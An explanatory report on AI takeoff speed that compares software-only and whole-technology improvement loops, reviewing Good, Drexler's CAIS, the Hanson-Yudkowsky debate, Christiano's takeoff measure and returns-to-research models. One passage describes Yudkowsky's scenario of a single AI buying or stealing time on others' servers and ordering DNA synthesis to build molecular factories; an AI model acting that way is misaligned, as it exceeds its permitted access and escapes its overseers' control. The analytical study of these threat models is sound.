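# Whole-technology improvement loops and software-only loops as drivers of AI takeoff speed

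## Takeoff speed and the inputs to AI progress

Takeoff speed is how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) would go from roughly human-level ability at AI research to far beyond it. AI systems that can do research can help build better AI systems, which are then better at research, creating a feedback loop. The speed of this loop may depend on what the AI has to improve. A programmer can rewrite a program and run it the same day, but a new factory takes years to produce its first goods. The question is whether AI can advance rapidly through better software alone, on existing hardware, or also needs better chips and more factories, robots and electricity. If it needs all of these, the slow physical steps might limit the pace of everything else.

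Takeoff speed is how quickly AI advances after it reaches human level at research. AI could reach that level in 2028 or in 2060, and in either case the takeoff could last a week or a generation. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff "fast" if it took minutes, hours or days and "moderate" if it took months or years. People still take part in AI development, though their share of some tasks is shrinking. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite a report by the AI developer Anthropic that AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

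### Compute and effective compute

Compute is the computing hardware, or the quantity of calculation, that developers use to train and run AI. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. If a developer with 10,000 chips rewrites its training program so that each chip does the work of three, its effective compute rises to 30,000 chips' worth with no new hardware.

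Gains of this kind have been large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), estimates that the training needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is a little under three orders of magnitude (factors of ten), or a doubling in training efficiency about every nine months. They add that a fuller account would also consider what models can do with their training and whether the gains depend on the scale of the model.

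Hardware has grown at the same time. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from Forethought, which studies the arrival of advanced AI, uses an estimate that effective compute for training has grown tenfold a year, doubling every three to four months. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings. That is twenty years if each doubling takes two years, or ten months if each takes one month.

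Effective compute is an input to AI, not a measure of intelligence. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper illustrates this with transistor counts. The best circuits went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent. Effective compute does track the size of an AI workforce fairly directly. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the supply of AI research labour as compute times efficiency, so doubling the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. He calls a runaway in this quantity a "labour explosion" and notes that a model of it is something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

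### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The argument for explosive self-improvement comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. The version usually cited is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which many writers date to 1965. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

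Even if all of Good's premises are true, the word "unquestionably" is open to doubt. As Ord points out, Good assumed that the process repeats, with each machine building the next. Each new machine is a better designer than the last, but it also faces a harder problem, because its predecessor has already made the easy improvements. If the difficulty grows faster than the skill, each generation adds less than the one before. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives the simplest case, in which each gain is half the previous one. A system that starts at 100 on some scale and gains 50, then 25, then 12.5 can keep improving itself forever without passing 200.

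The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) tried to supply what was missing. *The Singularity* recasts Good's passage as a series of premises. The critical one is that AI more intelligent than any human would soon lead to AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers based this premise on what he called a proportionality thesis: an increase in a system's intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Thorstad thinks that Chalmers gave this thesis far too little support, and that evidence from other fields counts against it. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the remaining fish are the hardest to catch. His main example is the semiconductor industry. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of its research fell 18-fold, and chips kept improving at their usual rate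 only because firms kept adding researchers and money.

That example weakens Good's argument less than it seems to, because the chip industry had to find its extra researchers among people, whose numbers grow slowly. If AI did all the research, every gain in efficiency would itself add researchers. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with AI research fully automated, even the present pace of efficiency gains would enlarge the automated workforce 100-fold over months or years. The population of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Whether progress accelerates therefore depends on whether the workforce grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, and Good gave no reason to expect one outcome over the other.

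Writers who take an intelligence explosion seriously also accept that it may not happen. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the size of the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" as the open problem. If returns grow only with the logarithm of the amount of thinking, an AI that reinvests all its gains soon stops making much progress, an outcome he calls an "intelligence fizzle". Cunningham and colleagues also conclude that automation need not lead to an explosion, because ideas may become harder to find or another input, such as compute or data, may run short.

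Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" has acquired several meanings. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Thorstad describes a model of this kind from Bostrom, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is up a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity; the curve is supposed to fit for a while and then fail. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Forethought uses the term more loosely still, for AI progress that feedback has made very fast. If AI packed five years of progress at today's rate into four months and then levelled off, that would be an intelligence explosion under Chan and colleagues' definition but not under Cunningham and colleagues'. This report uses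 Chan and colleagues' definition from here on. Cunningham and colleagues have a separate term, "self-sustaining acceleration", for progress that speeds up through feedback alone, with human labour and compute held fixed. The distinction is useful because such an acceleration could begin gently or stop early.

### Three feedback loops

The "machine" being improved in Good's passage could be the program, the hardware or both. Forethought divides the process into three loops by what the AI improves.

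In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods, which produces better AI on the same hardware. Fully automating this loop would replace the research and engineering staff of companies such as OpenAI. These staff do nearly all their work on computers, and the companies own the records of it, which they can use to train AI to do the same work.

In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design that make each chip better. It would replace the researchers at Nvidia, which designs AI chips; TSMC, which manufactures them; and ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto silicon. This loop needs no additional factories, but someone must fit the new technology into existing ones and produce a stock of new chips before any AI can run on them.

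The chip-production loop increases the number of chips. AI and robots would do all the jobs involved in building and running chip factories, including mining and transporting raw materials. Most of these jobs are physical, and they span a large part of industry. More factories would make more chips, the chips would train and run more AI, and the AI would design better robots to build more factories.

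Chan and colleagues distinguish only between software and hardware advances, and count both better chips and more chips as hardware. Separating the two is useful because better chips mostly require thought, which AI can supply without a body, while more chips require capable robots. Forethought concedes that the choice of three loops is somewhat arbitrary. Within the software loop, fine-tuning an existing model takes far less time than training a new one. Within the chip-technology loop, a factory can often start printing a new Nvidia design immediately, but an advance by ASML has to wait until someone builds and installs the improved machine.

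The whole-technology loop consists of all three loops and the energy, materials and manufacturing that support them, so it includes the software loop. AI that can run a chip factory can presumably still rewrite its own training code, and Forethought expects the earlier loops to continue once the later ones start.

### Strength and cycle time

A loop's strength is how much progress one cycle returns, and its cycle time is how long one cycle takes. Most of the confusion about takeoff comes from conflating the two, which Yudkowsky distinguishes with an example from nuclear physics. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago set off the first human-made self-sustaining fission reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones. The neutron level doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Fermi to watch it climb for 28 minutes and then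 shut it down. The growth was slow because the pile depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that came late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a factor of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times faster at the same strength. Yudkowsky offers this as a simple process to think with, not as evidence about AI.

Doubling time hides the difference because it combines both properties. In Ord's formula, slightly simplified,

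$$D = \frac{T}{\log_2 G}$$

where *D* is the doubling time, *T* the cycle time (Ord calls it generation time) and *G* the factor by which capability grows in one cycle. A loop that doubles its input in one second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in two. Now take two invented AI loops. One retrains a model every three months and gains 41% each time; the other builds a new round of factories every three years and gains a factor of 64. Both have a doubling time of six months. After a year, though, the retraining loop has delivered a fourfold improvement and the factory loop has delivered nothing at all.

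The strength of an improvement loop determines whether progress speeds up or fades. The usual measure is the returns to research, *r*, the number of times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. When research is fully automated, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, because each doubling of output adds enough AI labour to make the next doubling come sooner, and slows down if *r* is below 1. Published ranges for software include values above and below 1. Cunningham and colleagues calculate a loop's strength from its links. Suppose that algorithms 1% more efficient make a model 0.5% more capable, and that a model 1% more capable finds new algorithms 0.8% faster. Each 1% gain then produces a further gain of 0.4% (0.5 × 0.8). Strengths multiply along a loop, so one weak link weakens the whole loop, and where several loops feed the same quantity, their strengths add. Joining the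 chip loops to the software loop should therefore make the combination stronger, provided that every link helps at least a little, but it does not shorten the time needed to build a factory.

Cycle time can also change while the gain per cycle stays constant. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion", an idea he traces to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Human-level AI takes two years to design processors that run twice as fast. The AI then runs on the faster processors, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the whole infinite series ends within four years. The acceleration comes entirely from the shrinking cycle. This requires chip manufacturing to speed up as much as chip design, which is hard to believe because manufacturing involves factories.

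A fast takeoff would need much of both properties. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), a sceptical paper, presents this requirement as a dilemma. If the remaining improvements are easy to find, even an agent that searches at random finds them quickly, and in the paper's scenario for this case superintelligence gives only a 1.8-fold speedup. Intelligence gives a large advantage only if the search is hard, and a hard search is fast only if each test is quick. The paper accepts that digital work can meet both conditions, but argues that the advantage is bounded even there. Software research is digital work, so this exception covers the case that most advocates of a fast takeoff have in mind.

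The software loop currently has a much shorter cycle than the others. Forethought estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, bringing new chip technology into use takes many months, and building a factory takes years. But it considers the slower loops more likely to sustain accelerating progress by themselves if fully automated. It puts the chance at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, where twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots and factories. Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and they exclude regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, which would probably slow the building of mines and factories more than changes to code.

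## Drexler's account of improvement across the technology base

*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, sorts AI progress by task, while the newer account of software, chip-technology and chip-production loops sorts it by what the AI improves. The report, published by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes advanced AI as a growing set of services. A service is a task that a system performs for a person or another program, such as translating a document, steering a car or choosing the settings for a training run. Drexler calls the end point of this growth Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Because the set includes the service of developing new services, CAIS is also an account of how AI could speed up AI development.

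### From research tasks to a shared technology base

Drexler assumes that advances in AI will gradually make it possible to automate every human task. AI research consists of tasks that people now do, so AI can gradually automate it too. The argument is valid, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption, which he adopts "by hypothesis". Someone who doubts that AI will ever choose good research questions can accept the rest of the argument and conclude only that AI will automate part of the research.

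In Drexler's account, research is divided into tasks, including developing training algorithms, building benchmarks (standard tests of ability), searching for better network architectures and designing chips. A researcher can improve the architecture search without changing the benchmarks, and no single task requires a system that can do everything. AI services take over the tasks one at a time, and Drexler makes no assumption about the order or pace. The services' products, such as algorithms, trained components and development tools, join the technology base, a common stock that other developers and services can use. A better base makes the next round of research faster. For example, a new architecture might make a better programming assistant, which then helps its users build a better system for finding architectures.

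Some of this was already happening when Drexler (2018) gave *Reframing Superintelligence*, a London talk that preceded the report. A few years earlier, people had designed neural networks by hand. Drexler described AI systems that combined the same building blocks into networks that outperformed the human designs. He also recalled a senior person at the AI company DeepMind telling him that the laborious job of choosing hyperparameters, the settings that govern a training run, would require human judgement. A DeepMind paper then showed an automated method beating people at it. He granted that superhuman network design was "not revolutionizing the world".

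These systems searched within a range of designs that people had defined. Drexler expected both defining new ranges and fundamental innovation to depend on human insight "for some time to come". The speedup therefore comes at first from testing and applying human ideas more quickly, and only later from needing fewer of them.

### An example from engineering design

The most detailed example in Drexler's report is a set of services for engineering design. Suppose a customer wants a chip that runs neural networks on less power. A conversational service would turn the customer's requests and sketches into an informal description, and a second would turn that description into a formal specification, refining it with the customer. A design service would then generate candidate chips, simulate them, score them against the specification and try again, drawing on a library of earlier designs. Other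 services would screen the best candidates and compare them with rival designs. A manufacturer would produce the winner, and its users' experience would inform the next design. Meanwhile, a separate group of services would upgrade the design system itself, using new AI techniques and lessons from past projects.

The improvements from such a project reach the technology base at different times. If the project yields a better way to simulate circuits, other services can use the method at once, but the chip cannot run any AI until a factory has made it. Drexler's outline does not specify how long it takes to get from the screened design to deployment. While the factory makes the chip, the design services can work on their next project, using the new simulation method and any other improvements to the base.

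### Why the process needs no self-modifying agent

Later writers often pictured Good's machine as a single AI system that rewrites itself. Drexler calls such a system an AGI agent, meaning that it has artificial general intelligence and pursues goals in the world. He argues that AI research might produce such agents but does not need them, and that they have "no natural role" in recursive improvement.

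Drexler argues that an agent that can improve itself without limit must be able to do everything an automated research programme does, from devising algorithms to testing them. Putting all these functions inside one system makes none of them easier and adds the problem of making them work together. He also argues that a system would have to be good at developing AI before it could turn itself into a superintelligence, and its owners could use that skill for ordinary research first.

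Separating the system that does a job from the process that improves it also has practical advantages. Drexler gives the example of self-driving cars, which would learn slowly if each learned only from its own driving. If *N* cars send their experience to one developer, collecting a given amount takes 1/*N* as long as it would with a single car. A larger fleet can therefore shorten this physical stage of the process, although the cars have to be built first. The developer can also test new software before sending it to the whole fleet.

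Large language models, which spread after the report came out, weaken the argument from complexity. A single trained network can translate, write code and answer medical questions, so combining many abilities in one system has proved easier than the argument implies. But the way companies improve these models still resembles Drexler's account. Models now write most of Anthropic's code. That code joins the company's other software, and a separate training process produces the next model, rather than the models rewriting themselves as they work.

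The main consequence for takeoff speed is that acceleration can start sooner if ordinary research automation is enough to drive it, without a self-rewriting agent. A self-rewriting agent seemed to require a conceptual breakthrough, and Drexler complained that people who thought an intelligence explosion depended on such an agent had grown complacent. By 2019 he thought the mechanisms behind the acceleration were already operating.

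### What "asymptotically" means

Drexler describes the services as "asymptotically comprehensive" and the improvement as "asymptotically recursive". In mathematics, a curve gets ever closer to its asymptote, usually without reaching it. When a listener at the talk asked about the word "asymptotically", Drexler said he was probably abusing it. He meant that the services keep growing in scope and skill towards some arbitrary limit, and he added that calling them comprehensive was a bit like calling something infinite.

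The theory therefore does not depend on AI ever taking over the last research task. It also includes no timetable, since AI could be doing 99% of research tasks in 2030 or in 2090. Even when AI does nearly all the tasks, research may not go much faster, because the tasks left to people can delay the rest. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 95 days' worth of the work instantly. If people still need five days for what remains, the project goes 20 times faster. Better AI cannot speed it up further unless it takes over some of the remaining work.

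Drexler's description of recursive improvement has a similar gap. He says it would raise the amount of AI progress per unit of human effort "without obvious bound", but that ratio can rise without progress getting faster. For example, a laboratory that halves its staff and keeps its old pace has doubled its progress per unit of human effort.

### How fast the process could go

Drexler nevertheless thinks the process could be very fast. He calls research automation the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. As AI takes over more tasks, he expects the feedback loops to tighten and allow a pace of development with "no obvious limits". He writes of "AI progress at AI speed" but does not estimate that speed, the returns to research, or the cycle time.

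CAIS is compatible with a fast takeoff, although Drexler stresses that progress can be incremental, with no technological discontinuity. Small steps can follow one another quickly, and he says the progress of automated research could be "incremental, yet swift". He warns that familiar risks such as misuse and economic disruption are likely to arrive sooner than people expect, and that more extreme risks could too. He also says that if competing groups kept their tools to themselves, steep acceleration might open wide gaps between them, and the technology base would be shared only within each group.

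Drexler argues that whether human supervision slows this process depends on what the humans do. People can delay research by carrying out steps of it themselves, but they can set its goals, judge its results or watch for danger from outside the research loop without holding it up. He applies this to basic research on algorithms and training methods, which need not affect the world directly. Many applications will require extensive human involvement, but they are developed outside the loop.

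The reply works for setting goals and judging results if people can judge about as fast as the research moves. It is less convincing for safety monitoring. Monitoring causes no delay until it finds something alarming, but then someone may have to stop the research and investigate, and faster research will probably produce more alarms per month. Drexler does not discuss the nature of such interventions.

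### Hardware and physical production

Drexler's list of research tasks includes chip design, so his account covers more than software. But when he describes the recursive part of the process, he mostly means algorithms, architectures, training methods and the tools for developing them. In his longest discussion of hardware, he argues that there may already be enough of it.

The argument compares computers with brains, one task at a time. The reference machine performs 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations a second (one petaflop) and cost about $150,000 in 2017. Drexler works out what fraction of this machine a task needs when it runs at a human pace, and estimates what fraction of a brain's activity an equivalent task would need. Dividing one by the other gives the machine's capacity relative to the brain's:

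$$R = \frac{f_{\text{brain}}}{f_{\text{machine}}}$$

If a task takes up a thousandth of the brain but only a hundred-thousandth of the machine, the machine has the capacity of 100 brains.

| Task | Pace | Fraction of machine | Assumed fraction of brain | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising images | 10 images a second | 1/100,000 | 1/1,000 | 100 |
| Transcribing speech | Real time | 1/1,000,000 | 1/1,000 | 1,000 |
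| Translating text | 1 sentence a second | 1/10,000 | 1/100 | 100 |

Drexler concludes that the machine probably has at least ten times the brain's capacity. If so, people could already afford hardware able to do human-level work at superhuman speed, and would lack only the software. A software breakthrough could then have large effects immediately, because it would not require new chips.

The machine fractions come from published systems, but the brain fractions are Drexler's own judgement. No part of the brain does exactly what an image classifier does, and he invites readers to substitute their own figures. He also reports that other methods give much lower ratios. Estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom imply a ratio of 1, 1/1,000 or 1/10,000,000, depending on how much of the brain's detail a computer would have to reproduce.

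Drexler thought that training could be quick as well, with the same machine taking hours to train the image and speech systems and weeks to train the translation system. Forethought more recently estimated that training a leading model takes about three months, on far more hardware. Developers seem to have used their additional computing power more for larger training runs than for shorter ones, so the cycle time has not fallen as the hardware has improved.

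Drexler treats physical production mainly as something that AI would improve. In a passage on medical research, he remarks that radically better physical tools, perhaps from molecular-scale engineering, would not change his general picture of many AI systems automating many tasks. In the talk, he went further and predicted "an enormous expansion of productive capacity". Some of this would come from high-quality automation. More realistically, he thought, it would come from "physics-limited production technology", which presumably means production so advanced that only the laws of physics constrain it. He said that people were not currently willing to discuss this. He did not say that the new production would make more chips and so speed up AI research.

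The whole-technology loop thus goes beyond the recursive process that Drexler describes, because it adds the factories and robots of Forethought's chip-production loop. Factories take years to build, but they add a slow source of improvement without removing the faster ones. The parts of the technology base improve separately, so a better training method can come into use while a new chip is still in production. The broader loop would have to be slow only if each round of improvement had to wait for new physical equipment, and nothing in CAIS implies that.

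The premise could still be true. Researchers who ran out of computing power for their experiments would have to wait for more chips, however good their ideas were. Drexler expected access to large-scale computing to be critical for competitive AI research. His comparison with the brain does not rule out the premise, because it concerns the hardware needed to train and run a capable AI once someone has found the right methods. Finding them may take many failed experiments, which also use computing power.

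## Three senses in which an improvement loop can be broad

Drexler's technology base is broad in three ways. Many developers contribute to it, it includes chip design as well as algorithms, and its services eventually cover every human task. These properties don't have to occur together. A loop can involve one organisation or many, improve software alone or every input from code to electricity, and produce AI that is good at nearly everything or mainly at AI research. Someone who argues that a broad loop must be slow could mean any of these kinds of breadth, but only breadth of inputs makes building factories part of the loop.

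### How many organisations take part

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued on a blog about whether one AI project could improve fast enough to outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Hanson calls the scenario a "local" explosion. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage in which Hanson describes a single AI system and a small team that start with tiny resources and find one big innovation in software architecture.

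Hanson starts from the fact that people use tools to improve other tools. He accepts that a set of tools can improve especially quickly when the cycles are short and each tool helps the next one a lot. But such bursts usually end soon, and he counts no more than three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson's test case is the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help a team build better tools, which would help it build even better ones. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If self-improving tools could put one team far ahead of everyone else, Engelbart's was a good candidate. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that a useful tool depends on thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a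 large community of builders and users. He adds that firms copy one another, share standards and buy one another's products, so a leader's gains also reach its rivals and suppliers. He therefore expects AI to improve through a whole economy that trades many small innovations.

Yudkowsky focused on what produces improvements, which he thought had barely changed for most of history. Natural selection produced dinosaurs and cats, but apart from rare events such as the evolution of sex, its products did not change how it works. Scientists build on one another's discoveries, but with the same brain design as the first farmers. An AI that understood its own code could improve the process that finds improvements, then use the better process to find more. Yudkowsky expected a threshold below which an AI would hardly improve itself and above which it would enter runaway self-improvement. He answered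 the objection that each step might take exponentially more work by arguing that evolution produced humans under roughly constant selection pressure, without needing exponentially more time for each step.

Hanson doubted that this account fits history. He estimated that the arrivals of humans, farming and industry sped up growth by similar amounts, although only the first involved a new kind of brain. He also pointed out that an AI with full access to its own code may be unable to identify which changes to make.

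Yudkowsky admitted that he had not thought of farming when he considered major innovations, but he explained Engelbart's failure differently. He argued that Engelbart's team produced very little of the progress it used. If a team creates 1% of that progress and becomes 50% better at creating it, its overall progress rises by only 0.5%. Engelbart's tools did nothing to improve the chips and electricity he bought from others. Yudkowsky concluded that a project hoping for runaway improvement must produce as much of its own progress as possible in-house. Hanson thought this unrealistic. He replied that isolated groups are becoming more capable, but so are groups that trade, and the trading groups remain far ahead.

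Engelbart's failure is good evidence about human teams but weaker evidence about AI, because nobody on his team could redesign their own brain. Yudkowsky's alternative rests largely on evolution, and he called this part of his case "mere analogic reasoning". A contributor to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later discussion of whose predictions were better, counts it in Hanson's favour that the most useful AI systems have relied heavily on imitating human experts, but thinks it reasonable to postpone judgement on most of the other questions. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reports that Hanson might change his view if he saw single innovations that greatly improved a system.

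Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed less about speed than this suggests. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky describes "intelligence combustion", an outcome between the "fizzle" and the explosion. Each round of investment returns slightly more than was put in, and no single AI contributes more than a tiny fraction of the total. He attributes roughly this view to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed it. He also cites Hanson's prediction that the world economy would come to double every month to every year, which is far slower than a takeover in days but far faster than any growth in economic history.

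The number of organisations in an improvement loop does not by itself determine its speed. Suppose 20 firms each discover a different software improvement every month, publish it, and run everything on chips they already own. Each firm gains 20 improvements a month, instead of the one it would have gained if they had all kept their work secret. The loop involves many organisations but keeps the short cycle time of software. If Hanson is right about the value of sharing, sharing strengthens this loop, so his argument counts against one firm taking over the world but not against a fast takeoff.

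### How many kinds of input improve

The opposite case is a state that owns the whole chain from mines to models. Only one organisation takes part, but every input improves. The state avoids Engelbart's problem, since it can apply its best AI at every stage and nearly all the progress it uses is its own. But owning the chip factories does not make them quicker to build. If Hanson is right about trade, the state is also worse off without foreign specialists.

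In a 2008 post, Yudkowsky discussed the nanofactory, a hypothetical machine that builds things atom by atom, including copies of itself. He guessed that a modern computer sent back to 1950 would not let its owner take over the world, because making more computers requires a supply chain of chip factories. He thought a nanofactory with a library of designs might, because it contains its own supply chain. He concluded that improvements "cascade faster" once a project does its own manufacturing.

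That conclusion depends on the nanofactory needing no suppliers and building very quickly. Yudkowsky cites a calculation that some self-copying machines could spread across the Earth in two days. A state with ordinary mines and chip factories would also need no suppliers, but it would build more slowly. Yudkowsky also noted that independence comes in degrees, since a machine might make 99% of its own parts and still need one expensive chip from elsewhere.

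A project can also widen its inputs by buying them. Cunningham and colleagues model a loop in which better AI raises economic output, which pays for more chips and data, which in turn improve the AI. "Output" here can mean the whole economy's production or one AI company's revenue, and they think the company version is already under way. The company doesn't need its own mines, but it has to wait for its suppliers to expand.

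The intelligence explosion in Yudkowsky's 2013 paper starts with few inputs and later draws on many. A single AI rewrites its software and buys or steals time on other people's servers, so at first it needs no new chip factories. Once those gains run out, it emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules to order, some within 72 hours, and uses the products to build molecular factories. Although one AI drives the process, it relies on these outside laboratories at a crucial step.

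Forethought expects broader loops to distribute power more widely. It thinks a software-only intelligence explosion would favour the owners of AI chips and algorithms, probably in the United States, while one that also needed chip production would spread power across the industrial base and might heavily involve China and the Gulf states. This is plausible if different owners control different stages of the loop, but a state that owned every stage would keep the power to itself.

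### Christiano's measure of a slow takeoff

Ten years after the debate, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano revived Hanson's side of it. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) contrasts a breakthrough within a small group, or "fast takeoff", with a continuous acceleration spread across the economy or a large firm, or "slow takeoff". This wording links speed to the number of people involved, but his proposed measure uses only the growth of world output. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, he expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

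Output that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be an economic upheaval. Hanson's economy that doubles every month would count as a slow takeoff if a four-year doubling had come first. Bostrom used the term differently. According to AI Impacts, his slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries.

Christiano argues that takeoff will be slow because a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and a somewhat worse version of powerful AI would have almost as large an effect on the world. He concludes that weaker AI should transform the economy before powerful AI exists. By the same reasoning, weaker AI would also improve itself, but more slowly, so the acceleration would start earlier and build up.

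Nuclear weapons are the biggest exception he sees to this pattern. He thinks the best argument against his view is the gap between chimpanzees and humans, where a modest change in the brain seems to have produced an enormous gain in ability. He answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers will try to make even weak AI useful. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later summary of his dispute with Yudkowsky, he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

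*A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that steady technical progress can nevertheless count as fast on Christiano's measure, because AI may have little effect on the economy until it is nearly able to transform it. Suppose AI produces 1 unit of a world output of 1,000, and its output grows tenfold every year while the rest stays constant.

| Year | AI's output | World output | Growth over the year |
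|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | – |
| 1 | 10 | 1,009 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 1,099 | 9% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,999 | 82% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10,999 | 450% |

In these invented figures, AI grows at a constant rate, yet world output doubles within a year without first doubling over four years. The measure captures how suddenly AI affects the economy, which depends on both AI's growth rate and how much of the economy's work AI can do.

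### Narrow and broad capabilities

Christiano's second premise requires weaker AI to be useful across much of the economy, and Cunningham and colleagues describe how it might not be. They separate narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. In their account, only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so an AI could keep getting better at speeding up training programs while remaining a poor hospital manager. They acknowledge that faster progress in narrow capabilities would probably extend to other work with answers that are easy to check, including much of mathematics and coding.

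Let *E* be the percentage by which the rate of algorithmic improvement rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient, with human labour and compute held fixed. Progress in algorithms accelerates if *E* is above 1. Broad capabilities also depend on the passthrough, meaning how much a further 1% of efficiency adds to them. If the passthrough itself changes by *s*% for each 1% gain in efficiency, broad capabilities accelerate only if

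$$E + s > 1$$

If *E* is 1.2 and *s* is −0.5, algorithms improve at an ever-faster rate, but the growth of broad capabilities slows because *E* + *s* is only 0.7. The passthrough might fall like this if developers had enough data to train AI that beats people at well-defined optimisation, but too little for other practical work. Even a reliable measurement of *E* above 1 would therefore show only that progress in algorithms is accelerating.

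AI may also be good at only some parts of AI research. It could be excellent at making code run faster, which a computer can test easily, and mediocre at designing new architectures. If the code already runs at half its maximum speed, this work can at most make it twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", an acceleration that stops unless AI starts to improve the other parts. In a note for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of them list abilities specific to research among the reasons an acceleration could fizzle. They do not find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

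The range of an AI's abilities limits which inputs it can improve. A system that can only write software, for example, cannot run a mine. But breadth of abilities is different from breadth of inputs, because an AI that ran every mine, factory and power station in the chip supply chain might be useless in a classroom or a law court.

Hanson links breadth of ability to the number of organisations. In *How Different AGI Software*, he argues that general AI would need a range of abilities more like a nation's than a firm's, so we can learn little about it from a small team's success with a program that plays the board game Go. Language models partly undercut this argument, since one company can now sell a single model that does many kinds of work. However, this does not show that one organisation could have produced such a model alone, because the model learned from the writing of millions of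 people and runs on chips that other companies made.

If narrow capabilities come first, AI research could speed up greatly while world output hardly changes, so slow economic growth would be poor evidence that AI progress was slow. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system might eventually discover algorithms that learn from far fewer examples, which could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. World output might then double in one year without first doubling over a four-year period. That would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's measure, even if AI research had been speeding up for years.

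## When AI-driven software progress accelerates by itself

Many writers on takeoff apply to AI an equation that economists developed to study human research. It models two opposing effects, a growing research workforce and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, and explains why the returns to research, *r*, have a threshold at 1.

### Deriving the condition

Chan and colleagues use the equation in this form:

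$$\frac{dA}{dt} = L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software, *L* is the research labour that goes into improving it, and *dA/dt* is the speed of improvement. The exponent λ describes what happens when researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast; if it is lower, some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate of software efficiency:

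$$g = \frac{L^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of *A* divides the growth rate by 2<sup>β</sup>. Keeping the growth rate constant would take 2<sup>β/λ</sup> times as much labour, or 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times, where *r* = λ/β is the returns to research.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. The supply of labour is then compute multiplied by software efficiency, or *L* = *CA*, and compute *C* stays fixed. Each doubling of *A* doubles the labour. Progress accelerates if this is more labour than the harder problems require, which means that 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> must be less than 2, and so *r* must be greater than 1. Substituting for *L* gives the same answer:

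$$g = C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

The growth rate rises with *A* only if λ is larger than β.

The table below takes λ as 1 and supposes that the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Labour needed to keep the same pace after a doubling | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 times as much | 1.19 | 12.3 years |
| 1.0 | 2.00 times as much | 1.00 | 5.0 years |
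| 1.2 | 1.78 times as much | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
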